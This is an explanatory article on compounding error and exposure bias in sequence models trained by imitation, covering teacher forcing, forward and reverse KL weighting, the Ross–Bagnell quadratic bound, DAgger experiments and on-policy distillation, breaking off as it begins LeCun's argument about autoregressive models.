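# Compounding error in sequence models trained by imitation

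## How sequence models learn from recorded data, and where that data stops guiding them

A sequence model produces a series of steps one at a time, and each step depends on the steps before it. In language models, the best-known kind, the steps are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Other sequence models steer robots, generate video frame by frame or operate web browsers. Most sequence models start by learning from recordings, such as documents people wrote, recordings of human driving, or transcripts from a stronger model. The model learns to predict each step of a recording from the steps before it, and those predictions are then used to generate new sequences.

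During training, a sequence model predicts from a history that somebody else produced, but in use it predicts from a history that includes its own earlier output and any mistakes in it. When an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely, total error can grow faster than the length of the sequence. Specialists in imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn behaviour from demonstrations, call this growth compounding error. Specialists in text generation call the underlying mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Researchers in both fields have disagreed for more than a decade about how serious the problem is and what causes it. Much of the disagreement depends on a property of the training objective that takes a few lines of algebra to derive.

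### Next-token prediction, teacher forcing and sampling

A language model takes a prefix as its input. The prefix, or history, is everything in the sequence before the step now to be predicted. The output is a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. The chain rule of probability combines these outputs into a probability for a whole text, as in this three-word case:

Q(the cat sat) = Q(the) × Q(cat | the) × Q(sat | the cat)

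Here Q is the model and the vertical bar means "given". The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a sequence, which is 3 in this case. *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) points out that every probability distribution over sequences factorises in this way.

Training usually follows the principle of maximum likelihood: among the models available, choose the one that gives the recorded sequences the highest probability. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice developers minimise the summed negative logarithm of each step's probability, known as the log loss. A recorded token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

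During training, the model receives the recorded prefix as input at every position, whatever it would have produced there itself. This is called teacher forcing, which Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a translation into French, where the correct output is "Ils regardent" and a full stop. The input is a start marker followed by those three tokens, and the target is the same three tokens followed by an end marker, so the target at each position is the next recorded token. If the model favours some other verb after "Ils", its loss goes up, but it still makes the next prediction from "Ils regardent" rather than from its own wrong verb.

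Teacher forcing trains a model with a token-by-token objective that is the same as maximum likelihood over complete sequences, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. This equivalence follows from the chain rule of probability. Because every input is known in advance, a modern network can also compute the loss at all positions of a document at once.

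During generation, no recorded sequence supplies the prefix. In the simplest procedure, ancestral sampling, the computer draws a token at random from the model's predicted distribution, appends it to the prefix, computes the next distribution, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Huszár wrote that the recurrent networks of 2015 tended to have trouble recovering once an unlikely prefix had come up, and went on to produce a seemingly random string of symbols.

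### A language model as an imitator

In imitation learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in a given state. An expert is whatever produced the recorded sequences, and behavioural cloning means learning the expert's actions from those recordings by supervised learning, without any interaction. An early example was ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the late 1980s to drive a van from human demonstrations. Human drivers rarely strayed far from the road, so their recordings held few if any examples of returning to it.

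Rohatgi and colleagues formally describe how text fits the same scheme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives a matching account that includes the reward used in reinforcement learning.

| In a decision process | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far, that is, the prefix |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition to the next state | Append the token to the prefix |
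| Policy | The model's next-token probabilities |
| Expert | Whoever or whatever wrote the training text |
| Reward | None in next-token training; in reinforcement learning, often a single score when the response ends |

Under this reading, next-token prediction is behavioural cloning with the log loss. The only difference is that behavioural cloning also covers problems where the outcome of an action is uncertain.

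Text generation is an unusual decision process in two ways. First, its transitions are deterministic and fully known. Appending a token to a given prefix always has the same result, while a van may skid instead of going where it is steered. Second, the state is the current prefix, which contains every earlier state and action, a property that Rohatgi and colleagues call accretive. A van that drifts is back in a familiar situation once it returns to its lane, but a model that corrects a mistake in the next sentence must still continue from a prefix that contains both the mistake and the correction.

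The expert need not be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which covers both control and text generation, lets the expert be any policy and measures success only by how closely the learner matches its performance. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the expert is a mixture of everyone whose writing is in the corpus. In later stages it may be another model. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, describes the usual method of fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's responses. It notes that the states in this data are ones the teacher reached, whereas the deployed student conditions on its own output and the pages its actions bring up.

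### The weight of a prefix

The derivation also requires the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of each outcome's log probability under P minus its log probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose only two tokens can follow some prefix, with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a model predicts 80% and 20%. The divergence from truth to model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. The divergence from model to truth is different, at about 0.044 nats.

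Now let P be the distribution that the training data come from, and let P(s) be the probability that a sequence drawn from it begins with the prefix s. After s, the token a follows with probability P(a | s) and adds −ln Q(a | s) to the loss. The average loss at s is therefore

−Σₐ P(a | s) × ln Q(a | s) = entropy of P(· | s) + KL( P(· | s) ‖ Q(· | s) )

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect model would incur, because text is not fully predictable. The KL term is the excess due to the model. Training sequences pass through s with probability P(s), so the next step is to multiply both terms by P(s) and add up over all prefixes. By the chain rule again, the entropies sum to the entropy of the data as a whole:

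expected log loss = entropy of the data + Σₛ P(s) × KL( P(· | s) ‖ Q(· | s) )

Huszár writes this out for sequences of two symbols, and repeating the step extends it to any length H. Only the second part depends on the model. Maximum-likelihood training therefore reduces a weighted sum of next-token discrepancies, with each prefix weighted by its frequency in the data.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) show that the gradient for each token at a given prefix is the model's probability minus the target probability. Training therefore lowers a token's score when the model's probability is above the target and raises it when the probability is below. The more often a prefix comes up in training, the more often the model receives this correction there.

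If P(s) = 0, the prefix s drops out of the sum, so the model's predictions after s do not affect the loss. The true distribution P(· | s) is also undefined, because s never occurs. Two models could agree on every prefix that occurs in the data, yet after a prefix that never occurs, one could continue with sensible prose and the other with noise. Their losses would be identical, and more data from the same source would not distinguish them.

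Most possible sentences never appear in a real corpus. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, stress that speakers constantly produce new sentences, and that they would still produce sentences missing from a sample many orders of magnitude larger than any existing training set. One of their examples, a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke, has probably never occurred in any sample of English. It is obviously more probable than a string of garbled words, but both have a count of zero in a finite training set.

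Language models handle new sentences well because a network computes all its predictions with the same parameters. Adjusting those parameters to fit prefixes in the training data also changes the predictions for prefixes that are not in it. This effect is called generalisation, and it alone determines what the model predicts after such a missing prefix.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Researchers have studied how models behave on prefixes that never occur in training by using artificial languages, where they can say exactly which prefixes have probability zero. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a Transformer, the standard network design behind language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This language has two rules: the counts must match, and no a may follow a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule,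 so it never begins a training string, but adding two b's would still make the counts match.

The trained model did so for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers then trained two more versions with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples of how to complete the forbidden prompts and one on poisoned examples. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss on ordinary strings but completed the forbidden prompts very differently.

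*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compares network designs without changing the loss. It reports how often each design matched the counts for the same language, averaged over five runs. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would match them for 15% of forbidden prompts.

| Network design | Lowest test loss | Counts match, permitted prompts | Counts match, forbidden prompts |
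|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |

The Transformer had the worst loss by a small margin but did best where the data gave no guidance. Results varied widely between runs, and Mészáros and colleagues report each design's lowest loss and highest accuracy, which may come from different points in training. Results were similar, however, on a language of nested brackets. The LSTM and the Transformer had nearly equal losses there, and both kept the rule on at least about 96% of permitted prompts, but on forbidden prompts the LSTM kept it 54% of the time and the Transformer 98%.

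Mészáros and colleagues suggest, in an informal argument, that networks extend the simplest rule consistent with their data. As support, they show that their Transformer first learned to put a's before b's, and only later also learned to make their numbers equal. Most of the networks did much better than chance on prompts that the loss ignored. This matters for compounding error because it shows that a model's behaviour after a prefix that training did not constrain can be good as well as bad.

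Training data guides a model almost as little on strings of tiny probability as on strings of probability zero. This matters because natural language arguably has few strings of probability exactly zero, since people write all sorts of things. Reizinger and colleagues show the effect for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution that has this ability by construction, then alter only the two most probable answers after a few long prompts, which is enough to make the answers wrong. Long prompts of this exact form are so rare that the change adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, and the amount added shrinks towards zero as the prompts get longer. The result proves that such a distribution exists, but not that training is likely to find it.

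### Weighting by the model's own prefixes

The KL divergence in the log loss runs from the data to the model. Reversing it and applying the chain rule once more gives

KL( Q ‖ P ) = Σₛ Q(s) × KL( Q(· | s) ‖ P(· | s) )

The weight of each prefix is now Q(s), how often the model itself produces it. A prefix that the model often reaches therefore counts heavily, even if it is rare in the data. The comparison at each prefix also changes direction. The forward divergence is large when the model gives little probability to something the expert does, so minimising it favours models that cover everything in the data, even if they also produce some output that the expert never would. The reverse divergence is large when the model does something the expert would hardly ever do, so minimising it favours models that keep to safe behaviour and may ignore part of the expert's range.

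Huszár argued that the reverse divergence better matches what people want from generated text, since a reader judges the samples and never sees what the model left out. He also explained that one can't simply switch to it, because computing it requires the true probability of sequences the model generates, and a corpus supplies only examples. Treating the corpus itself as the true distribution gives every new sentence probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The choice of direction matters only when the fit is imperfect. Both divergences are zero when the model equals the data distribution, but otherwise they differ in which errors they tolerate.

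Suppose a certain typing error begins 0.1% of training sequences but 2% of the sequences the model generates. The log loss weights this prefix by its frequency in the training data, 0.001, but in use the model has to continue from it 20 times as often.

Suppose also that the model's predictions are poor immediately after the typing error, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and good after every other opening, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. The average discrepancy at this position is about 0.0105 nats under the training weights, and the typing error accounts for 5% of it. Over the model's own sequences, with the divergence still taken from truth to model, the average is about 0.0198 nats, and the typing error accounts for half. Perfect predictions after the error would lower the training loss by a barely noticeable 0.0005 nats, but would halve the discrepancy on sequences the model generates.

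The log loss does penalize the error itself. Producing it 2% of the time instead of 0.1% adds about 0.016 nats to the loss at the first step, roughly thirty times as much as the poor predictions that follow. A model that fitted the first step exactly would make the error as rarely as the expert does, and the factor of 20 would fall to one. This is the intuition behind the finding that a sufficiently good fit limits drift, the movement of a model's sequences away from the distribution it learned from.

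Next, suppose that the error never occurs in the data, but the model makes it 2% of the time. This adds about 0.020 nats to the loss at the first step, so training still discourages the error. But the steps after the error have zero weight in the loss, so one in fifty of the model's sequences continues from a prefix that training never covered. The model cannot rule out such prefixes completely, because the standard output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. The classical analysis of imitation learning assumes the worst about behaviour in such states, and therefore concludes that the total error can grow with the square of H.

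LeBrun and colleagues devised a way to measure whether real models produce faulty prefixes more often than these occur in the training data. The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so they made a language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an OpenAI model design from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn. They trained new models on a million samples of that output, then compared the new models' probabilities for 500,000 fresh samples with the true probabilities.

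The new models gave genuine sequences too little probability, especially the rarest ones. One model's error fell to almost nothing on training sequences after about five passes, but persisted on fresh sequences. Increasing the training data to 30 million sequences reduced the shortfall at first, but the improvement then levelled off. To find which sequences received the missing probability, the researchers damaged the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens, up to 30 times each. The model gave the heavily damaged sequences more probability than they had in the true language. Text is sampled according to the model's probabilities, so such a model will produce damaged text too often. The models were small by present standards, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones, but the direction of the effect matches the typing-error example.

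### Frequency and importance

The weight P(s) is how often a prefix occurs, which can differ greatly from how much depends on what follows it. For example, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that when web agents are fine-tuned, the standard loss gives every token of a response equal weight, whether it belongs to the action the agent will carry out or to filler in the reasoning before it. If a response has 200 tokens and the click that submits an order takes up five of them, the click receives 2.5% of the weight.

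*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an early OpenAI paper on learning from human preferences, raises three objections to maximum likelihood training. The first is that the objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The second is that it pushes a model to imitate all demonstrations, including the poor ones. The third is that sampling takes the model away from the distribution it was trained on, which can degrade its output.

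To address this, they collected human judgements of which of two summaries was better, trained a reward model to predict those judgements, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its summaries scored well. A penalty based on KL divergence kept the model close to the supervised model it started from. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. This is good evidence that summaries could be improved beyond what imitation alone achieved. It cannot show which complaint mattered most, because the new method changed both the objective and the source of the training sequences. *SLiC-HF* (2023) emphasises the demonstrations, noting that reference summaries often come from web documents of middling quality and that a model trained to maximise their likelihood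 inherits that limit.

These complaints are about training by maximum likelihood alone, and few widely used language models are now trained only that way. Piskorz and colleagues list the main methods of current post-training, the stages after pre-training: supervised fine-tuning on high-quality reasoning, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities.

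A reward can directly change how often each kind of sequence appears in the training data, and so how much weight the log loss gives it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a toy task in which a model multiplies a string of random plus and minus signs. Some training examples are long and work through the product step by step, while others are short and state only the answer. After next-token training, the model produces both kinds in the same proportions as the training data, and its short answers are right only about half the time. The next stage samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. The first round of this is again next-token prediction, with the same loss but a different mixture of long and short examples. If 10% of the examples were long and the model always got those right, discarding the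 wrong short answers would raise the share of long ones to about 18%.

Distillation removes the obstacle that made the reverse divergence impractical in 2015. When the expert, or teacher, is a model, its probabilities can be computed for any prefix, including one the student wrote. On-policy distillation trains the student on responses it generates itself, using the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a common version that minimises the reverse divergence at those prefixes. To save computation, it compares only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities. According to *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), training on the student's own prefixes avoids the mismatch that affects off-policy imitation, in which the sequences come from another source.

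Piskorz and colleagues separate two choices that this recipe combines, which are whether the teacher or the student writes the prefixes and which direction of the KL divergence is used at each prefix. The two chain-rule expansions given above pair teacher prefixes with the forward divergence and student prefixes with the reverse divergence, which is one reason practitioners use those pairings. The other combinations are also possible when the full probabilities are available. The usual on-policy method only approximates minimising the sequence-level reverse divergence, because each update treats the sampled prefixes as fixed and so ignores how the model's parameters affect which prefixes it reaches.

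The teacher's training data is also limited, so its probabilities for a prefix unlike anything in that data rest on generalisation alone. Piskorz and colleagues observed an extreme case with a student and teacher whose outputs overlapped little. Early in training, the student's responses degenerated so far that at later positions the teacher's probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The student's probabilities were nearly as flat, so the measured divergence was small even though neither model's predictions were informative. Only the earlier positions provided useful correction, which extended further into the response as the student's opening tokens improved.

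## The case that copying an expert makes errors compound

The oldest account of compounding error comes from robotics, where researchers traced it to the lack of examples of recovering from mistakes in expert recordings. They also proved how bad the errors can get, then designed and tested a remedy.

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN was a tiny driving network that used five hidden units to turn an image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction. An early version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau replaced these scenes with live human driving. The network learned to match the person's current steering direction from the current camera image.

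Pomerleau expected two problems. One was that the training set would never include images taken with the van out of position. The other was that a long straight stretch would fill the training set with nearly identical images, and the network might then forget how to handle curves.

He generated the missing states with software. From each camera image, it made 14 shifted and rotated copies, which showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side and at angles of up to 6 degrees. For each copy, a simple model calculated the steering target that would bring the displaced van back to the point the person had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

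The original image and its 14 copies then replaced 15 of the 200 examples in a buffer, and the network made one training pass over the whole buffer. The program discarded old examples whose steering directions resembled those of the new ones, so that a straight stretch of road could not replace all the examples of curves. After about 50 of these rounds, which took five minutes with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen.

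*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing this kind of shift, and notes that the problem has often recurred in research on self-driving cars. But his remedy is hard to apply to other tasks, because it requires knowing both how the world looks from a displaced position and what the expert would do there. For a van on a road, both can be worked out well from geometry. The remedy also covers only the mistakes its designer anticipated. One ALVINN network learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on the right, then swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left.

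### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the problem into a theorem. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The learner's error rate, ε, is the probability that it chooses a different action, averaged over the H steps of the expert's own sequences. Developers can estimate this number from recordings they have held back from training. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost over H steps. Then

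J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Hε. With an error rate ε of one in 1,000 and a sequence of H = 100 steps, the expected number is 0.1, whereas the theorem allows an extra cost of 10. Doubling the length raises the expected number of mistakes to 0.2 and the allowed extra cost to 40. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the extra cost as the smaller of H and H²ε, since H steps can cost at most H.

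Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof, which in outline runs as follows.

1. Let εᵢ be the learner's error rate at step i, measured on the expert's states. These rates average ε, so they add up to Hε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert also reaches. The probability that its first mistake comes at step i is therefore at most εᵢ.
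3. It follows that the probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ.
4. If the learner has made no mistake by step t, it pays what the expert pays. If it has made one, assume the worst, which is an extra cost of 1 at this step.
5. The extra cost at step t is then at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ. Adding this up over all H steps counts each εᵢ at most H times, so the total is at most H × Hε, or H²ε.

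Only the fourth step of the argument is pessimistic, because it assumes the worst possible behaviour from the first mistake to the end. Early mistakes add the most to the sum because more steps follow them. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is H(H + 1)ε/2, about half the stated bound. The sum reaches the full H²ε only when all the errors fall on the first step.

Ross and Bagnell constructed a three-state problem in which exactly this happens. In the start state, the expert takes action 1 to reach a good state, then repeats action 2 to stay there at no cost. The expert never enters the third state, though it would choose action 1 there. The learner takes the wrong action in the start state with probability Hε and chooses action 2 in the other two states.

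This learner can go wrong on the expert's recordings only at the first of the H steps, so its error rate is Hε/H = ε. But the wrong first action leads to the third state, where the learner keeps choosing action 2 and incurs a loss of 1 at every step. Its expected total loss is therefore Hε × H. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, one run in ten goes wrong and incurs a loss of 100, for an average of 10. No smaller bound can hold for every problem if only ε is known about the learner.

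The example is only limited evidence against behavioural cloning. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a single demonstration is enough to learn this task perfectly, since it shows the right action in both states the expert visits. The theorem converts a given error rate into a cost, regardless of the number of demonstrations. So the example proves that a policy with a low error rate can have a high cost, but not that a sensible learner with plenty of data would end up with such a policy. Foster and colleagues later showed that training with the log loss can avoid the quadratic cost under certain conditions.

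### A model that copies its own mistakes

In workshop notes from 2006, Matti Kääriäinen had already found quadratic error growth in sequence prediction. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell quote the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Kääriäinen's setting is closer to text generation than the three-state problem is, because each prediction takes the previous output as an input.

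In Sokolov's simplified version, the correct sequence repeats one label, such as 1, 1, 1. At each step the model copies the previous label with probability 1 − ε and flips it with probability ε. Under teacher forcing the previous label is always correct, so each step is wrong with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, a sequence of 100 steps contains one mistake on average.

In use, the previous label is the model's own. After one flip the model copies the wrong label from step to step, until another flip happens to restore the right one. A step is therefore wrong whenever the number of flips so far is odd. If pₜ is the probability that step t is wrong, then

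pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − ε) + (1 − pₜ)ε

The first term covers a wrong label that the model copies, and the second a right label that it flips. Rearranging gives 1 − 2pₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2pₜ), so each step multiplies the quantity 1 − 2p by the same factor. The sequence starts from a correct label, which means that

pₜ = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]

and adding this up over H steps gives

expected mistakes = H/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹] / 4ε

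The table applies the formula to an error rate of 1%.

| Steps (H) | Mistakes under teacher forcing | Mistakes when the model reads its own output | Bound: the smaller of H and H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 1,000 |

Growth is close to quadratic only while Hε is small. A reply to *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, explains why. In long sequences the flips start to cancel each other out, and the total approaches half the number of steps, which is no better than random guessing.

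According to the same reply, the lower bound applies to predictors that see only the current input and the previous prediction. This restriction matters for language models because a model that reads its whole prefix could look up the first label, which determines all the others in the simplified version. The example proves that a predictor with a measured error rate of 1% can have an error rate of nearly 50% in use, but a model with a long memory need not behave this way.

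The blog post also describes predicting each label from the full input, without using earlier predictions. An error rate of ε then leads to only Hε mistakes. This works when the input determines every label, as when a program assigns a part of speech to each word of a finished sentence. It is little use for writing new text, where each word has to fit the ones before it.

### Training on the learner's own states

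If the trouble is that the learner trains on one set of states and acts in another, a natural remedy is to collect expert actions in the states the learner reaches. Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways to do this.

Forward training uses a separate policy for every step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions at step 1. The learner then takes step 1 with that policy and hands control to the expert, whose actions at step 2 become the training data for the second policy, and so on up to step H. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will encounter in use. If earlier policies tend to make a certain mistake, later ones train on the expert's recoveries from it. The drawback is that a task with 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and nobody can use the result until the last one is ready.

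The other method, SMILe, starts with the expert in full control and gradually hands over to a mixture of learned policies. In each round, a new policy learns from the expert's actions in the states that the current mixture reaches, then takes over a small share of the expert's decisions. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and picks a learned policy at random for each decision. Because early policies stay in the mixture, poor ones continue to cause mistakes. After 20 rounds with the setting that Ross and Bagnell used, the first policy, which saw only states the expert reached, would still make about 11% of the decisions.

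Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to produce a single policy. It works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself. At every state it reaches, the expert states what action they would take. The system records this answer, but the learner's own action is the one it carries out.
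3. The new pairs of states and expert actions join all the earlier data.
4. A new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developer chooses the policy that does best in validation. Keeping all the old data prevents the learner from forgetting situations it has mastered. In one variant, the expert controls a randomly chosen share of the time steps in step 2, and this share shrinks from round to round. This helps early on, when a poor policy would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one never visits.

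### Recoverability and the linear guarantee

How much DAgger can help depends on how much one wrong action can raise the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The recoverability constant, u, is the largest such increase, compared with letting the expert act from the start. A driver who drifts half a metre can be back in position within seconds, so u is small. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the expert can do nothing, and u may be as large as H.

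Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error rate ε on its own states satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uHε

The proof uses a series of hybrid policies, in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert takes the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and each disagreement adds at most u. The expected number of disagreements over all H steps is Hε, so the extra cost is at most uHε. If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, this bound is 0.1 when u is 1 and 10 when u is 100. The bound for behavioural cloning is also 10.

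In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) suggests interpreting H in the older bound as the length of time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the task. For example, a long drive on a road where mistakes are easy to correct is then a series of short problems.

The guarantee also requires a low error rate on the learner's own states, which DAgger achieves through no regret. A learning method has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each round of DAgger measures a policy on the states it visits. If some fixed policy would do well on all the states collected, the successive policies must also do well on average, each on its own states. The best of them must be at least as good as the average, and DAgger keeps that one. Ross and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed is roughly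 proportional to uH when each round supplies unlimited data.

According to Bagnell, either some policy in the series makes only about Hε mistakes, or the collected data become too hard for the learner to fit. The second happens in Kääriäinen's example. A learner that sees only the previous label cannot tell whether that label is right, so the expert's corrections contradict one another and no such policy can satisfy them all. DAgger changes the states the learner trains on, but it cannot supply the information the learner lacks.

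The no-regret argument also relies on conditions that hold for linear predictors and some other simple models. Bagnell acknowledges that the argument does not formally cover every learner, but reports that the method often works well anyway.

Interaction does not help in every problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, DAgger and other methods that query the expert cannot improve on behavioural cloning. The proof constructs a task in which the learner incurs a large loss whenever it reaches a state that the demonstrations missed. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* states that this unavoidable loss is proportional to the number of states times H², divided by the number of demonstrations. This is compatible with the DAgger guarantee, which is also quadratic when u is as large as H.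 The case for interaction is therefore strongest in tasks where an expert could repair the learner's mistakes but the learner has never seen how.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. The first game was Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. They chose a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. When it fell, the game put it back in the centre of the track. A person demonstrated the steering. The learner was a linear controller that computed a steering angle five times a second as a weighted sum of the colour values in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

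Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were all very similar. Bagnell puts its failures at about three or four per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

Bagnell uses this experiment to rule out other explanations. Overfitting is unlikely, because the cloned controller's error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training recordings. More data from the expert did not help. A linear controller was not too simple for the task, since DAgger produced one that stayed on the track. The comparison is convincing because the two methods used the same kind of model and similar amounts of data, and differed mainly in who was steering when the examples were collected.

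A linear controller that can stay on the track may still be unable to reproduce a person's steering exactly. A class of models is realizable if it contains the expert's exact behaviour and misspecified if it does not. Bagnell considers realizability far too strict an assumption for most practical problems. If he is right, a cloned policy will retain some error however many recordings it is trained on, and what happens after a mistake will still matter.

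In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact effect of each move. The learner chose which of four buttons to press from a description of the area around Mario and his recent actions. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages averaging about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 examples.

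Behavioural cloning again stopped improving as expert data accumulated, because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle and the expert data therefore had no examples of Mario standing right up against one. When the cloned policy jumped too late, Mario got stuck there, often until time ran out. DAgger collected examples of this situation, and the policy it trained learned to get free.

The simplest version of DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980. A version in which the expert's share of control halved each round did slightly better, at 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the expert freed Mario when he got stuck in the early rounds, so the data covered more than one obstacle. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, the learner progressed more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended. Even the best policy covered only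 about 70% of an average stage. Training on its own states fixed one specific failure, but the learner still fell short of a planner that could see the consequences of every move.

The third test, on handwriting, is the closest to language modelling. A program read about 6,600 words from left to right, one letter image at a time, and could use its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. As in text generation, an output's only effect was to become part of a later input.

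| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| With the previous letter, using DAgger | 85.5% |

Teacher forcing, in the second row, still did better than ignoring the previous letter. DAgger reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 14.5%, or by about a ninth, a much smaller gain than in the games. The words averaged about eight letters, so errors had little room to build up, and each new image gave the program fresh evidence of the correct letter. Ross and colleagues also note that the previous guess was only a small part of the input. The effect of compounding therefore seems to depend on how much a model relies on its own output and how much new information it receives along the way.

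DAgger also worked outside simulation. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees in dense forest nearly as well as the pilot did. Most of its remaining crashes had a different cause. The controller reacted only to what it could currently see, so it would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, then hit it sideways while avoiding the next.

### The need for an expert on call

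Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". The learner must also try driving, and someone must correct it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still starts from the same contrast between offline methods, which train on the expert's states, and interactive methods, which train on the learner's.

DAgger therefore needs an expert who can be consulted in any state the learner reaches. In the kart experiment, 20 rounds required about 20,000 steering decisions, a little over an hour of a person's time at five decisions a second. For most of that time, the person had to steer a kart that did not respond. The Mario expert was a program, so its 100,000 answers took only computing time. A real vehicle adds another problem, because the early rounds put a poor driver in control. Pomerleau's shifted images avoided both problems, but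 only because he could calculate what the driver would have done.

Most recorded text comes without such an expert. An old web page shows only how its author continued from their own words, and nobody can ask the author how they would have continued after a model's mistake. A stronger language model can take the expert's place, as in on-policy distillation, which makes it possible to apply DAgger to language-model agents.

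## The case that generating one token at a time must fail at length

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound describes a worst case, and a particular policy may do far better. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has made a stronger claim about language models. He argues that because they generate one token at a time, their long answers must go wrong, however good the training.

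LeCun put the argument most briefly in a series of tweets, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces. The correct answers to a question form a tree, which branches wherever two of them first differ. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token leaves this tree. An answer of H tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ᴴ

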